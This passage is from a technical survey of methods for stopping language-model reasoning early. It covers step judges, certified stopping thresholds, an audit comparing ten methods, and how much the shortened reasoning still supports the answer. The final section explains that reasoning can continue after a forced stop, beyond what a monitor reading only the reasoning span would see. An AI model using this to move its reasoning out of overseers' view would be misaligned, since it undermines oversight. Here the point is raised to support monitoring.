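Suppose one chunk lowers the success rate from 60% to 55% and another lowers it from 50% to 10%. With accurate estimates, the any-success label is positive for both, while the other two labels are positive for the small drop and negative for the large one. But the ratio label is noisy. If a chunk leaves the success rate at exactly 50%, comparing two sets of 16 rollouts still labels it negative about 17% of the time.

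The judge, StepWiser, is a language model that reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, then writes an analysis followed by a verdict. Xiong and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matched the label. They compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter models on ProcessBench.

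| Label | Classifier | StepWiser |
|---|---|---|
| Any success | 38.9 | 53.8 |
| Ratio | 35.7 | 60.5 |
| Success plus progress | 39.7 | 61.9 |

With the ratio label, leaving out the written analysis lowered StepWiser's score from 60.5 to 47.9. Not balancing positive and negative examples lowered it by the same amount, because the judge then approved too many steps.

Xiong and colleagues also used StepWiser while the reasoner was writing. If the judge rejected a chunk, the software deleted it and the reasoner tried again, up to five times. With the success-plus-progress label, average accuracy over MATH-500 and a second set of problems rose from 57.4% to 63.2%. On MATH-500, the finished solutions averaged 661 tokens, and the software discarded another 426 on average. A step judge can thus make reasoning more accurate, but in this experiment the gain required more tokens.

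StepWiser mixes judgments of validity and prospects in training. It prompts the model to look for errors in the new chunk, but uses labels that depend on how rollouts turn out. Its good score on ProcessBench, which tests it against human judgments of validity, suggests that the two kinds of judgment usually agree in short solutions, where a wrong step tends to make the rest wrong.

Xiong and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the method on models that write long reasoning traces. They note that splitting such a trace at blank lines gives more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. At 150 steps, sixteen rollouts per step would mean 2,400 completions for one trace. If each completion were half as long as the trace, the total would be about 5.4 million tokens. Generating one 16-token partial answer at each of the same 150 points would take 2,400 tokens, not counting the stored prefix.

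### Repairs, lucky answers and borrowed reasoners

A rollout can reach the correct answer by fixing a mistake in the prefix. Suppose a prefix ends by wrongly stating that Allen is 89. If the rollout corrects this because the ages no longer add up to 162, it counts as a success for that prefix. A valid step can also get a low score because the reasoner makes a mistake later. Xie and colleagues compared rollout labels with human labels on part of PRM800K, using rollouts from seven different models. The labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of the steps.

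To handle repairs, they have another language model read each successful rollout and disqualify it if it corrects the step in question. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. Disqualifying these rollouts makes sense for judging whether a step is valid, but it would mislead a stop model. A reasoner that reliably repairs its mistakes still has a good chance of succeeding after making one, so not counting those successes makes continuing look less worthwhile than it is.

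Some definitions of correctness don't allow for repairs. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a prefix as erroneous once it contains a wrong step, whatever comes later. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work never formally defined step correctness, and proposes that any solution with an incorrect step must end in a wrong answer. Under the first definition, a trace that wrote 89, corrected it to 99 and then reached 109 would still be erroneous, so a stop model trained on such labels would never learn to stop at 109.

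Rollouts also can't distinguish a sound derivation from a wrong one that happens to reach the right number, so they give bad reasoning a high score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) warns that training on final answers alone can reinforce such reasoning. Scoring bad reasoning highly does little harm if a stop model only has to return correct answers, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to check the reasoning.

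The chance that a partial solution will succeed also depends on which model continues it. Yang, He and colleagues had a Qwen model and a Llama model complete the same 1,000 solutions, all written by the Qwen model, and labeled each step from eight rollouts. The models' labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and on fewer in solutions with more steps. Some of the mismatch must be sampling noise, since even one model would not reproduce its own labels exactly. But a weaker reasoner also fails to complete some prefixes that a stronger one can finish, so the labels should come from the reasoner that the stop model will work with.

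Results also depend on where a step ends. When Xiong and colleagues split the smaller model's solutions at blank lines instead of into chunks, StepWiser's score with the any-success label fell from 36.1 to 32.4. The software can take a partial answer at any token, so readiness depends much less on how the text is divided.

### Comparing steps and crediting segments

Since single scores are noisy, some developers train on comparisons between steps, much as LoCo compares two endings of one prefix. Step-DPO, from 2024, trains the reasoner to prefer a correct next step to a wrong one after the same correct prefix. rStar-Math, from 2025, trains a separate preference model on pairs of steps whose estimated values in a tree search are far apart. The wide gap makes noise less of a problem, because eight rollouts can't reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from 60% but rarely confuse 10% with 90%.

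Agrawal and colleagues used comparisons to train process reward models to accept fewer wrong steps. Their method, PRISM, applies the usual logistic loss for preference pairs to a right and a wrong step that follow the same prefix. They took about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K and created more by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, for a total of about 220,000. On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the model accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%.

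They focused on wrongly accepted steps because these do more damage than wrongly rejected ones when a judge picks among many solutions. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts all of them and 69% of the wrong ones. A random pick from the accepted solutions is then correct 59% of the time, no matter how many solutions are generated. A judge that wrongly rejects some correct solutions only has to look at more solutions. Stopping has a similar asymmetry, since only a wrong decision to stop is final.

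But PRISM's extra pairs would be awkward for training a stop model, which should detect a correct answer that arrives early. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a solution to a quadratic equation states the final root before the simplifications that lead to it. Their training treats this as a wrong next step even if the root is correct.

DASH, the method in *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026), assigns credit to parts of a trace without step labels or rollouts. It searches the trace for places where the reasoner states an answer, such as "the answer is 107", and compares each stated answer with the answer key. A segment between two stated answers gets positive credit if the later answer is correct and negative credit if it is wrong. If the reasoner in the pie-chart example had stated 107, then 106, then 107 again, the segment leading to 106 would get negative credit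 and the segment leading back to 107 would get positive credit.

Each repeated confirmation of a correct answer earns less credit, and in the basic version the penalty for a segment that leads to a wrong answer grows with the segment's length. Scoring each segment is more precise than S-GRPO, which applies one advantage to every token of a response. It also takes much less computation than the progress bonus of Qu and colleagues, although it judges a segment by a single stated answer instead of a change in the chance of success.

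DASH trains the reasoner itself rather than a separate stop model. Lee and colleagues combined it with DR-GRPO, a version of GRPO that removes a bias related to response length. For a 4-billion-parameter reasoner, average accuracy over four sets of mathematics problems rose from 58.1% with DR-GRPO alone to 59.5%. On AIME 2025, however, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%, even though DASH is meant to stop the reasoner from abandoning correct answers, which it did most often on that set. Responses were the same length with and without DASH, but the reasoner gave up on its approach 41% less often with it.

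A stop model could use the same stated answers as checkpoints without requiring the reasoner to generate any extra text. It would still have to predict which answers the reasoner will keep. DASH needs the rest of the trace and the answer key to identify a segment that led away from the correct answer.

### When step judgments help a stop decision

For questions with short answers, a partial answer is the most direct evidence of readiness, because it is the answer the user would get if the reasoning stopped there. Dong and colleagues list the stopping rules closest to their own, and most of these use trial answers or the reasoner's confidence. No published experiment appears to compare a process reward model with partial answers for deciding when to stop the same reasoning traces.

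Validity scores are likely to do badly in such a comparison because a repeated step can still be valid. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) describes a test in which a Math-Shepherd process reward model ranked nine reasoners by the quality of their traces. Math-Shepherd ranked Phi-4-Reasoning first, but a method that penalizes repetition ranked it eighth on the same mathematics questions. Phi-4-Reasoning tended to repeat itself, and each repeated step was valid. Math-Shepherd would also give high scores to a reasoner that had found the answer and kept checking it.

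Checking whether each step is valid also fails to catch the typical premature stop. In the ages example, the partial answer is 99 at the first two checkpoints. A step that derives 99 as Allen's present age is valid, but the question asks for his age in ten years. A judge has to compare the step with the question to see that the reasoning isn't finished, and the halter had to learn to make this comparison.

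Step judgments are more useful for deciding when to ask for a partial answer. PUMA, the method from *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, uses its detector of redundant steps for this purpose. Even its fallback for reasoning models stuck in a loop requires an earlier trial answer with a minimum confidence.

They may also help to recognize a reasoner that is getting nowhere. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied how often Qwen3-8B went back on its own reasoning in 6,000 traces on AIME problems. Traces with an isolated early correction often still ended in a correct answer. Traces that ended in a wrong answer more often had clusters of serious reversals late in the trace. A stopping rule based on these clusters did better than a length limit when applied in the early or middle part of a trace. For judging complete traces, a moderate length limit was still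 competitive.

This kind of evidence could complement confidence, which is least reliable when the answer is wrong. *When Is Thinking Enough?* cites a finding that reasoning models are overconfident, especially about incorrect answers, and that they become more overconfident as they reason for longer. Most rules that use partial answers would stop on a wrong answer that the reasoner has repeated with rising confidence. A judge that found the mistake could justify more reasoning if the reasoner was able to fix it. Otherwise, stopping would still be the right decision.

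The case for judging steps is strongest when partial answers are long or hard to compare, as they are for programs. In a proof, the reasoning is the answer, so a stop model has to check whether every step is valid and whether the last one reaches the conclusion. A verifier like LeanPRM's could check the steps, but something like the halter would still have to check whether the proof has reached its conclusion.

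## How learned stopping compares with simpler rules

Most stop models described so far need recorded traces and labels, and some need access to the reasoner's hidden states. Before training one, an operator should know how much more it would save than a rule that needs no training.

### What a fair comparison needs

Most papers measure savings against full reasoning. For example, *Stop When Enough* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method, REFRAIN, uses 20% to 55% fewer tokens than standard step-by-step prompting, with equal or better accuracy. REFRAIN looks for redundant reflection and adjusts its own thresholds, without training. But a static budget also saves tokens by shortening every long trace, so a comparison with full reasoning can't isolate how much a method's stopping decisions contribute.

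Dong and colleagues used the static budget as their baseline. They applied every rule to the same recorded traces, so no rule could benefit from luckier sampling, and they counted the tokens in every partial answer. They also set the same limit on lost questions for every rule, because any rule can save more tokens by losing more questions.

The static budget could be set to many lengths, spaced 128 tokens apart up to 1,024 and 256 apart after that. Restricting it to the 14 checkpoints that the learned rule uses reduced its average savings by 2.7 percentage points, which made the learned rule look better than it was.

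### Certifying a limit with Learn-then-Test

Suppose an operator allows a rule to lose at most 5% of all questions. Trying many thresholds on a sample and keeping the most aggressive one that loses under 5% is risky, because with enough thresholds, one of them may pass by luck. *Learn-then-Test*, a general statistical method for choosing settings like these, limits the chance of such a mistake. Dong and colleagues apply it as follows:

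1. Train the classifier on one set of questions and keep a separate calibration set with known answers.
2. List the candidate rules from most cautious to most aggressive. For the static budget this means from long to short, and for the learned rule from high thresholds to low ones.
3. Take the first candidate and count the calibration questions it loses.
4. Calculate how likely a count that low would be if the candidate's true loss rate were exactly 5%. If the probability is at most 5%, certify the candidate and test the next one.
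5. Stop at the first candidate that fails, and use the cheapest of those that passed.

The probability in step 4 is a p-value from the binomial distribution. If a candidate loses *k* of *n* calibration questions and the limit is α, then

p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k)

With 500 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, a rule exactly at the limit would lose 25 on average. It would lose 16 or fewer about 3.4% of the time and 17 or fewer about 5.6% of the time, so a candidate can lose at most 16 questions and still pass. A certified rule therefore usually loses well under 5%. Even a candidate that loses nothing needs at least 59 questions to pass, because 0.95⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.05.

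Testing the candidates in a fixed order removes the need to correct for the number of tests. The procedure can certify an unsafe candidate only if it passes the first unsafe one on the list, which happens at most 5% of the time. This gives 95% confidence that every certified rule stays within the limit, provided that later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

At these sample sizes, the learned rule's saving depends heavily on the choice of test. When Dong and colleagues replaced the exact binomial calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, a looser general-purpose bound, the average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%.

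### Fifteen combinations of reasoner and task

The learned rule is LearnStop, the logistic regression with eight inputs, trained on the no-loss label. Dong and colleagues tested it on 15 combinations of four reasoners and five benchmarks. For each combination, they randomly split the evaluation questions into calibration and test halves 50 times and averaged the results. Each cell below gives the percentage of tokens saved by the static budget and then by LearnStop, when at most 5% of questions may be lost and the serving system can branch from stored computation.

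| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1, 45.7 | 33.6, 50.6 | 16.5, 8.2 | 1.3, 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 13.7, 25.2 | 18.3, 28.7 | 22.9, 18.8 | 21.2, 14.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1, 26.0 | 33.4, 19.2 | 24.2, 19.8 | 30.2, 23.9 |
| AQuA | 18.7, 29.1 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0, 11.0 | 4.7, 19.2 | not tested | not tested |

On average LearnStop saves 22.7% and the static budget 20.5%, but the differences are much larger on individual tasks. On free-form mathematics with the two Qwen3 models, LearnStop saves 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the static budget, at almost the same accuracy. On MMLU-Pro it saves less than the static budget with every reasoner, by as much as 14.3 points with Qwen3-32B.

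Some of the smaller differences are unreliable. Dong and colleagues sampled new traces twice for two of the combinations and retrained the rule each time. LearnStop's lead on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B stayed between 15.7 and 19.4 points, but on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B the result ranged from 5.2 points behind to 3.4 points ahead.

The static budget does well on MMLU-Pro because the reasoners get many of its questions wrong. Full reasoning fails on 18% to 41% of them, compared with 3% to 8% in Qwen3 mathematics. Stopping early on these failed questions can't lose a correct answer, so the static budget saves tokens on every one that runs long without lowering accuracy. A learned rule that waits for signs of a settled answer may let the same traces continue. GPQA-Diamond has just as many failures, but some of its correct answers settle very late. One in ten correct answers settles only after about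 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, depending on the reasoner, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro. A single budget for all questions has to allow for those late answers, whereas a learned rule can stop sooner on the other questions.

Rules that watch a single signal did worse than either. Dong and colleagues tried confidence in the partial answer, its entropy, a jump in confidence, and agreement between successive answers. Certified together as one policy, these four rules saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. Agreement on its own saved less in 14. A signal that is sometimes confident about a wrong answer can stay within the 5% limit only with a very cautious threshold, which then stops few traces early. (These are simplified versions of published rules, so the results don't rank the original systems.)

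LearnStop gains by combining signals. Removing its two confidence inputs reduced the saving by 9.7 points on Qwen3 mathematics, but raised it for all four reasoners on MMLU-Pro. A more flexible classifier made of decision trees averaged a saving of about 22.9% over the 15 combinations, almost the same as the logistic regression, so the inputs or the amount of training data are more likely to be the limit than the type of classifier.

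The ranking also depends on how many losses the operator accepts. As the limit rises from 5% to 20%, the leading method changes at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations. On GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, LearnStop goes from 14.6 points ahead to 3.6 behind. On MMLU-Pro with the same reasoner, it goes from 14.3 points behind to 2.0 ahead.

If the operator has to pay to resend the prefix for each partial answer, LearnStop with 14 checkpoints loses its lead on mathematics with Qwen3 once a resent token costs between 2.6% and 7.9% as much as an output token. If the interface charges 25% of the output price for resent tokens, LearnStop saves nothing on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, while the static budget still saves 23.6%. Checking less often reduces the cost of resending but gives the rule fewer chances to stop.

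### What other guarantees cover

Wu and colleagues were the first of these groups to apply Learn-then-Test to stopping a trace. Their method, Thought Calibration, averages the hidden states within each reasoning step, compresses them to 256 numbers and applies a linear classifier. The method then averages the classifier's scores over ten steps and compares that average with a certified threshold.

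The limit applies to the classifier's error in predicting, for instance, whether the early answer matches the final one, so it doesn't directly limit how many correct answers the rule loses. The version trained on correctness was overconfident, while the version trained on matching mostly stayed within its limits.

Thought Calibration saved up to 60% of the tokens without lowering accuracy on questions from the same collection as its training data, although this test had only 50 questions. On three other benchmarks, it saved up to 20%. It was more efficient than a static budget on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond but only as efficient on MATH-500.

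Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, set two thresholds. The upper one stops the reasoning when a signal such as confidence is high enough. The lower one gives up when confidence is not rising fast enough, and it increases with the number of tokens used, ω:

lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c × (ω − sB)))

Here *B* is the maximum number of tokens, *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values the threshold can take, *c* sets how steeply the threshold rises, and *s* sets when it rises. A reasoner at 40% confidence might continue early in the trace but be cut off later at the same confidence.

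Each threshold has its own limit. The upper threshold's limit covers stops on wrong answers, including wrong answers that full reasoning would also have given, which Dong and colleagues don't count as losses. The lower threshold's limit covers giving up on questions that the reasoner would have solved, with a larger penalty when more of the later answers are correct. Wang and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to each candidate threshold's measured error rate and keep the candidates whose total stays under the limit, rather than testing them in order. In 40 random splits of AIME problems, each with 50 for calibration, thresholds chosen with this margin generally stayed within the limit on new questions, while those chosen without it often exceeded it.

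Giving up helps when many questions are too hard for the reasoner. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA questions to vary the share that Qwen3-8B could solve. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold accounted for most of the improvement. When half or fewer were solvable, the upper threshold alone let many traces run to the maximum length, and adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a static budget gives part of this benefit without estimating whether a question is solvable. Like Dong and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that no single signal was the most efficient at every limit. They included the token count among their signals but did not use it as the baseline for the others.

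### Moving a rule to another task

All of these guarantees require new questions to resemble the calibration questions. Dong and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by calibrating each rule on one benchmark and using it unchanged on another, with the same reasoner. The static budget and LearnStop each broke the 5% limit in 18 of the 44 benchmark pairs. At worst, the static budget lost 50.8% of the questions and LearnStop lost 45.0%.

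Nearly all the failures came from moving to a task with longer traces. With Qwen3-8B, a static budget calibrated on GSM8K lost 22.6% of the questions on MATH-500, and LearnStop lost 21.6%. Moving to a task with shorter traces rarely broke the limit but made the rules too cautious. The static budget then saved 6.7% on average, compared with 24.3% for a properly calibrated one. LearnStop protected no better than a fixed length, even though its inputs describe each question.

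Wang and colleagues report milder results. Their upper threshold held up fairly well when they calibrated on short traces and tested on long ones, but the lower threshold, which depends on length, did not. Their limits also held when they calibrated and tested on different datasets, AIME and GPQA-Diamond. Both have difficult questions with long traces, so this is probably a smaller change than going from GSM8K to MATH-500.

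Recalibrating on the new task brought average losses back under 5% in all 44 pairs tested by Dong and colleagues, even when LearnStop kept its old classifier. With the Qwen3 models, the old classifier then saved 23.1%, slightly more than the static budget's 21.1%, and retraining it raised the saving to 28.2%. With the two reasoners distilled from DeepSeek-R1, LearnStop saved 14.3% even after retraining, compared with 19.4% for the static budget. An operator who changes tasks therefore needs new calibration questions in any case, and should check whether a learned rule is still worth using.

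### An audit of ten methods

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a broader comparison of ten stopping methods, covering five reasoners and eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and factual accuracy. They tested every method on the same replayed traces of up to 32,000 tokens and included the tokens spent on checks in the token counts. They left the training-free methods at their default settings and retrained TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration for each reasoner.

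They also calculated what a *hindsight oracle* would achieve. For each question, the oracle uses the answer key to pick the shortest of several fixed budgets that gives a correct answer. The table shows average accuracy on the five mathematics and science benchmarks for the oracle and some of the methods.

| | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
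| No reasoning | 29.7% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 29.7% |
| Full reasoning | 59.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| Hindsight oracle | 70.1% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| DEER | 57.3% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| PUMA | 56.4% | 79.9% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| TERMINATOR, retrained | 30.2% | 45.0% | 57.2% | 63.3% | 28.6% |
| Thought Calibration, retrained | 49.3% | 66.1% | 30.8% | 51.9% | 55.3% |

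The oracle beats full reasoning with every reasoner and uses fewer tokens, but part of its advantage is luck, because it gets several attempts at each question and needs only one to succeed. On a yes-or-no question, five independent guesses would include the correct answer 97% of the time. This may explain much of the oracle's lead on the factual benchmarks, one of which has only two possible answers. There R1-Qwen3-8B scored 54.0% with full reasoning and 73.0% with the oracle. The gap between the oracle and real methods is therefore an upper estimate of what better timing could add at these budgets.

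DEER, which needs no training, was more accurate than both retrained stop models with all five reasoners. Accuracy alone could be misleading here, since a method that stops earlier also saves more. Nguyen and colleagues combine the two in a single score:

score = share of the accuracy gap closed × (oracle's tokens / method's tokens)

The gap is measured from no reasoning to the oracle, and the token ratio can't exceed 1. DEER again beat both trained methods on this score with all five reasoners. On gpt-oss-20b, it scored 0.381, compared with 0.216 for Thought Calibration and 0.089 for TERMINATOR.

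The score depends on a particular trade-off between accuracy and savings. A method called Statistical Early Exit kept gpt-oss-20b's full accuracy of 82.4% but scored 0.191, half of DEER's score, even though DEER lost five points of accuracy. An operator who can't accept that loss would rank Statistical Early Exit higher. The audit doesn't compare the methods at a common limit on lost questions, so it can't show which one saves most at an acceptable loss.

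Results were worse outside mathematics and science. On programming, Gemma 4 E4B was the only model on which any method scored above 0.15. Its best score, 0.468, came from Thought Calibration, a trained method. On the factual benchmarks, stopping Qwen3.5-4B with DEER gave 46.5% accuracy, below both full reasoning (56.9%) and no reasoning (52.4%).

### Why the retrained stop models did so badly

These results differ sharply from those in the original papers. Nagle and colleagues found that TERMINATOR saved tokens with little loss of accuracy. Their comparison also used the same traces for every method, and TERMINATOR did better than a retrained Thought Calibration. In the audit, Thought Calibration was more accurate than TERMINATOR with three of the five reasoners.

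The two studies tested TERMINATOR on different reasoning models. That alone is unlikely to explain such large losses, because TERMINATOR did worse than no reasoning at all on R1-Qwen3-8B, which is closely related to Qwen3-8B, where it originally did well.

The training data differed too. Nagle and colleagues used mathematics, programming and science, while Nguyen and colleagues trained only on mathematics. But in Nagle and colleagues' own tests, a TERMINATOR trained on one subject tended to stop later on others, which increased token use more than it reduced accuracy. The audit found mainly stops that came too early. If its average gives the five benchmarks equal weight, TERMINATOR must also have lost accuracy on mathematics, the subject it was trained on. Otherwise, accuracy on the two science-oriented benchmarks would have had to fall by about 94 points on average to produce the 37.4-point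 drop on gpt-oss-20b.

The labels are a more likely cause. TERMINATOR's original labels start where the trace first derives the final answer, but Nguyen and colleagues searched for the nearest position from which the reasoner could exit with a valid answer. A lucky early guess could pass that test. If every later position then counts as a stop, the stop model learns to stop before the trace derives the answer. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b answers 38.1% of these questions correctly, so lucky guesses could produce many such labels.

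The threshold could also have contributed. Nagle and colleagues argue against calibrated thresholds because calibration needs data from the target task and may not transfer. But a fixed, uncalibrated threshold isn't guaranteed to work on a new task or reasoner either. Running the original TERMINATOR on Qwen3-8B in the audit's replay system, then changing the labels, data and threshold one at a time, would show which of these matters. Until then, the audit is good evidence that trained stop models are hard to reproduce, but weaker evidence that they can't work.

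### When more reasoning loses a correct answer

Many stopping methods assume that once a reasoner can answer correctly, it will still be able to later. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by comparing each correct answer at one method's exit with the answers at other methods' later exits on the same trace. With gpt-oss-20b, the later answers were wrong 0.8% of the time on AIME 2026, 3.6% on MATH-500 and 13.3% on GPQA-Diamond. The highest rate was 20.6%, for R1-Qwen3-8B on HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy.

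Some of these errors come from sampling. A reasoner that answers correctly 90% of the time from any prefix would also seem to lose the correct answer 10% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they chose random exits and sampled eight answers at each. They used *isotonic regression* to find the best-fitting sequence of success rates that never falls, then simulated how large the apparent drops would be if those were the true rates.

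Suppose three exits give 4, 7 and 5 correct answers out of eight. The best fit that never falls averages the last two, giving 50%, 75% and 75%. Observed accuracy drops 25 points between the second and third exits and doesn't drop for the other two pairs, so the average drop across the three pairs is 8.3 points. Subtracting the average drop in the simulations leaves the *excess reversal*, the part of the drop that sampling noise doesn't explain.

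The average excess reversal was 1.17 percentage points, and the largest was 3.55, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, another factual test. So more reasoning sometimes hurts, but the effect is small when averaged over all pairs of exits, and accuracy still rises overall as reasoning gets longer. This average could come from slight declines in many traces or large declines in a few.

Some methods use binary search to find the shortest sufficient prefix, which assumes that every longer prefix also works. A single reversal can send the search in the wrong direction. Conformal Thinking makes a weaker assumption, that the error rate over all questions moves in one direction as the threshold changes. This can hold even if some individual traces reverse. Wang and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation.

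The guarantee of Learn-then-Test with a fixed order doesn't depend on the risk moving in one direction. Wu and colleagues chose the order because they expected that pattern. If the risk reverses direction, the procedure may stop at a failing candidate and miss a safe one further down the list that uses less computation.

Nguyen and colleagues also divided failed exits into three kinds. An exit can come *too early*, before the reasoner has a reliable answer. It can follow a *reasoning collapse*, in which the reasoner passes a correct answer and never returns to one at a later exit. The trace can also be *noisy*, switching between correct and incorrect at least ten times. Early exits caused most of the failures for most methods on the two reasoners analyzed, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B, especially for TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration. Collapses and noisy traces were less common, but methods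 often failed on them. A higher threshold could prevent many of the early exits, but it would use more tokens and make collapses more likely to cause failures.

### When a trained stop model is worth having

A static budget, certified on the operator's own questions, is the sensible first choice. A trained stop model is worth adding when the reasoner gets most questions right, its answers settle at very different points on different questions, and partial answers take little compute to obtain. Qwen3 on free-form mathematics meets all three conditions if the serving system can branch from stored computation. The operator can also test both kinds of rule and choose from the results. Dong and colleagues certified static budgets and LearnStop together, testing each family at half the error level, and used whichever passing rule needed the least compute. This saved 23.7% on average, more than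 using either family for every combination of model and dataset. With a branching system, it came within 3.6 points of the better family in every combination except GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, where it had only 99 calibration questions and fell 11.6 points short.

A small classifier can work with little training data. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, LearnStop led by 15.0 points when trained on 50 questions and by 17.0 when trained on 500. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, training on 50 questions gave a lead of only 4.3 points instead of 11.5. Where LearnStop led, it took about 2,200 to 5,200 requests to save as many tokens as the full training set had used, not counting the work of finding the correct answers. TERMINATOR needs far more preparation, and the audit gives little reason to expect a better result without careful checks.

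Average savings can mislead when the aim is speed. In a test on a real serving system with Qwen3-8B, response times fell in line with token counts. On MATH-500, LearnStop took 80% as long as full reasoning, and the static budget took 93%. But on MMLU-Pro, the static budget was faster on average and shortened the slowest responses more. With the static budget, nine in ten responses finished within 48 seconds, compared with 63 seconds for LearnStop and 139 for full reasoning.

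An operator who can change the reasoner can instead use a model that has learned when to skip reasoning, such as AdaptThink, a version of the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On MATH-500, AdaptThink used 56.3% fewer tokens than the original model, with slightly higher accuracy, while the best certified rule on the original saved 24.9%. On MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink saved less than the static budget and got wrong 9.5% of the questions that the original had answered correctly, above the 5% limit for the certified rules.

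With any stopping rule, an operator can't tell from ordinary use how many correct answers are lost by stopping early, because the reasoner never produces the answer it would have reached. To measure these losses, the operator has to let the reasoner finish on a sample of questions with known answers, then recalibrate the rule if the losses exceed the limit.

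## What an early stop leaves for a reader to check

An early stop can keep the correct answer but remove the steps a reader would need to check it. This matters to a user who wants to see why an answer is right, and to anyone who monitors a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. Both also need to know where the reasoning is, and an early stop can make that hard to tell.

### Reasoning that continues after the stop

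A reasoner sometimes keeps reasoning after the software closes its reasoning. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied two stopping rules, DEER and Dynasor, to four reasoners on five sets of mathematics and science questions. Dynasor stops when successive trial answers agree. At each stop the software inserted the end-of-reasoning marker, and Koh and colleagues counted how often the reasoner wrote a second marker in the middle of its answer, which suggests that it was still reasoning until then. The token counts below are averages for reasoning plus answer.

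| Reasoner | Second marker, DEER | Second marker, Dynasor | Tokens, full reasoning | Tokens, DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 5,635 + 769 | 4,157 + 1,059 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% | 4,156 + 547 | 3,262 + 1,252 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% | 5,510 + 822 | 3,743 + 917 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% | 4,868 + 636 | 2,707 + 2,282 |

DEER shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning by 44%, but the answers became more than three times as long, so the total length fell by only 9%. For R1-Qwen-14B, the reasoning was 22% shorter and the total length fell by 4%.

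None of the four reasoners wrote a second marker with full reasoning. On MATH-500 with R1-Qwen-14B, second markers were rare when DEER had removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of responses when it had removed more than nine tenths. The text before the second marker often contained words like "Wait" and tended to be longer when the stop had removed more reasoning.

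Koh and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, which determines how much weight a language model gives each earlier token when it predicts the next one. They raised the attention score of the inserted marker while the reasoner wrote its answer. With DEER and R1-Qwen-14B, the share of responses with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and answers became about half as long. Average accuracy rose slightly, but on the 99 MATH-500 responses that had originally continued reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. In some of those responses, the extra reasoning had compensated for stopping too soon.

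Counting markers can also miss continued reasoning. When Koh and colleagues blocked R1-Qwen-14B from writing a second marker, its answers grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens and became less accurate.

In their audit, Nguyen and colleagues used a broader test that also looked for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually" in the answer. By this measure, Qwen3.5-4B continued reasoning after nearly half of the earliest stops, and the rate rose again for late stops. Gemma 4 E4B's rate peaked at about 20% for early stops and approached zero for later ones, while gpt-oss-20b almost never continued. Most detections rely on a single word, and "actually" can appear in an ordinary answer, so the true rates may be lower.

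When reasoning has moved into the answer, a user who reads the whole response can still follow it, but a monitoring program that reads only the text between the two special tokens would miss it.

### How well the remaining reasoning supports the answer

Nguyen and colleagues also used a DeepSeek language model to evaluate the reasoning that came before each stop. The model received the question, reference information, the shortened reasoning and the final answer. It scored how well the reasoning supported the answer on a scale from 10 to 100 and identified the main flaw. The researchers sampled 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers for each combination of reasoner, benchmark and method. The table gives average scores for correct answers, first with full reasoning and then with DEER.

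| Reasoner | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programs) | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.2, 66.3 | 88.4, 82.8 | 89.4, 79.1 | 88.8, 79.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.9, 90.3 | 90.2, 83.7 | 95.8, 85.1 | 90.8, 80.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.2, 87.7 | 93.8, 86.6 | 93.1, 85.6 | 93.7, 66.7 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 76.2, 70.6 | 66.8, 62.9 | 89.1, 83.2 | 87.2, 63.7 |

DEER's scores are lower in every cell, although all these answers are correct. The two other training-free methods in this test show the same pattern. The three methods lose roughly 4 to 17 points on programs and 5 to 13 on MMLU-Pro, but 10 to 32 on the factual questions of TruthfulQA. On GPQA-Diamond, the loss depends more on the reasoner. It is at most 6.3 points for the two Qwen3.5 models and 15 to 19 for gpt-oss-20b.

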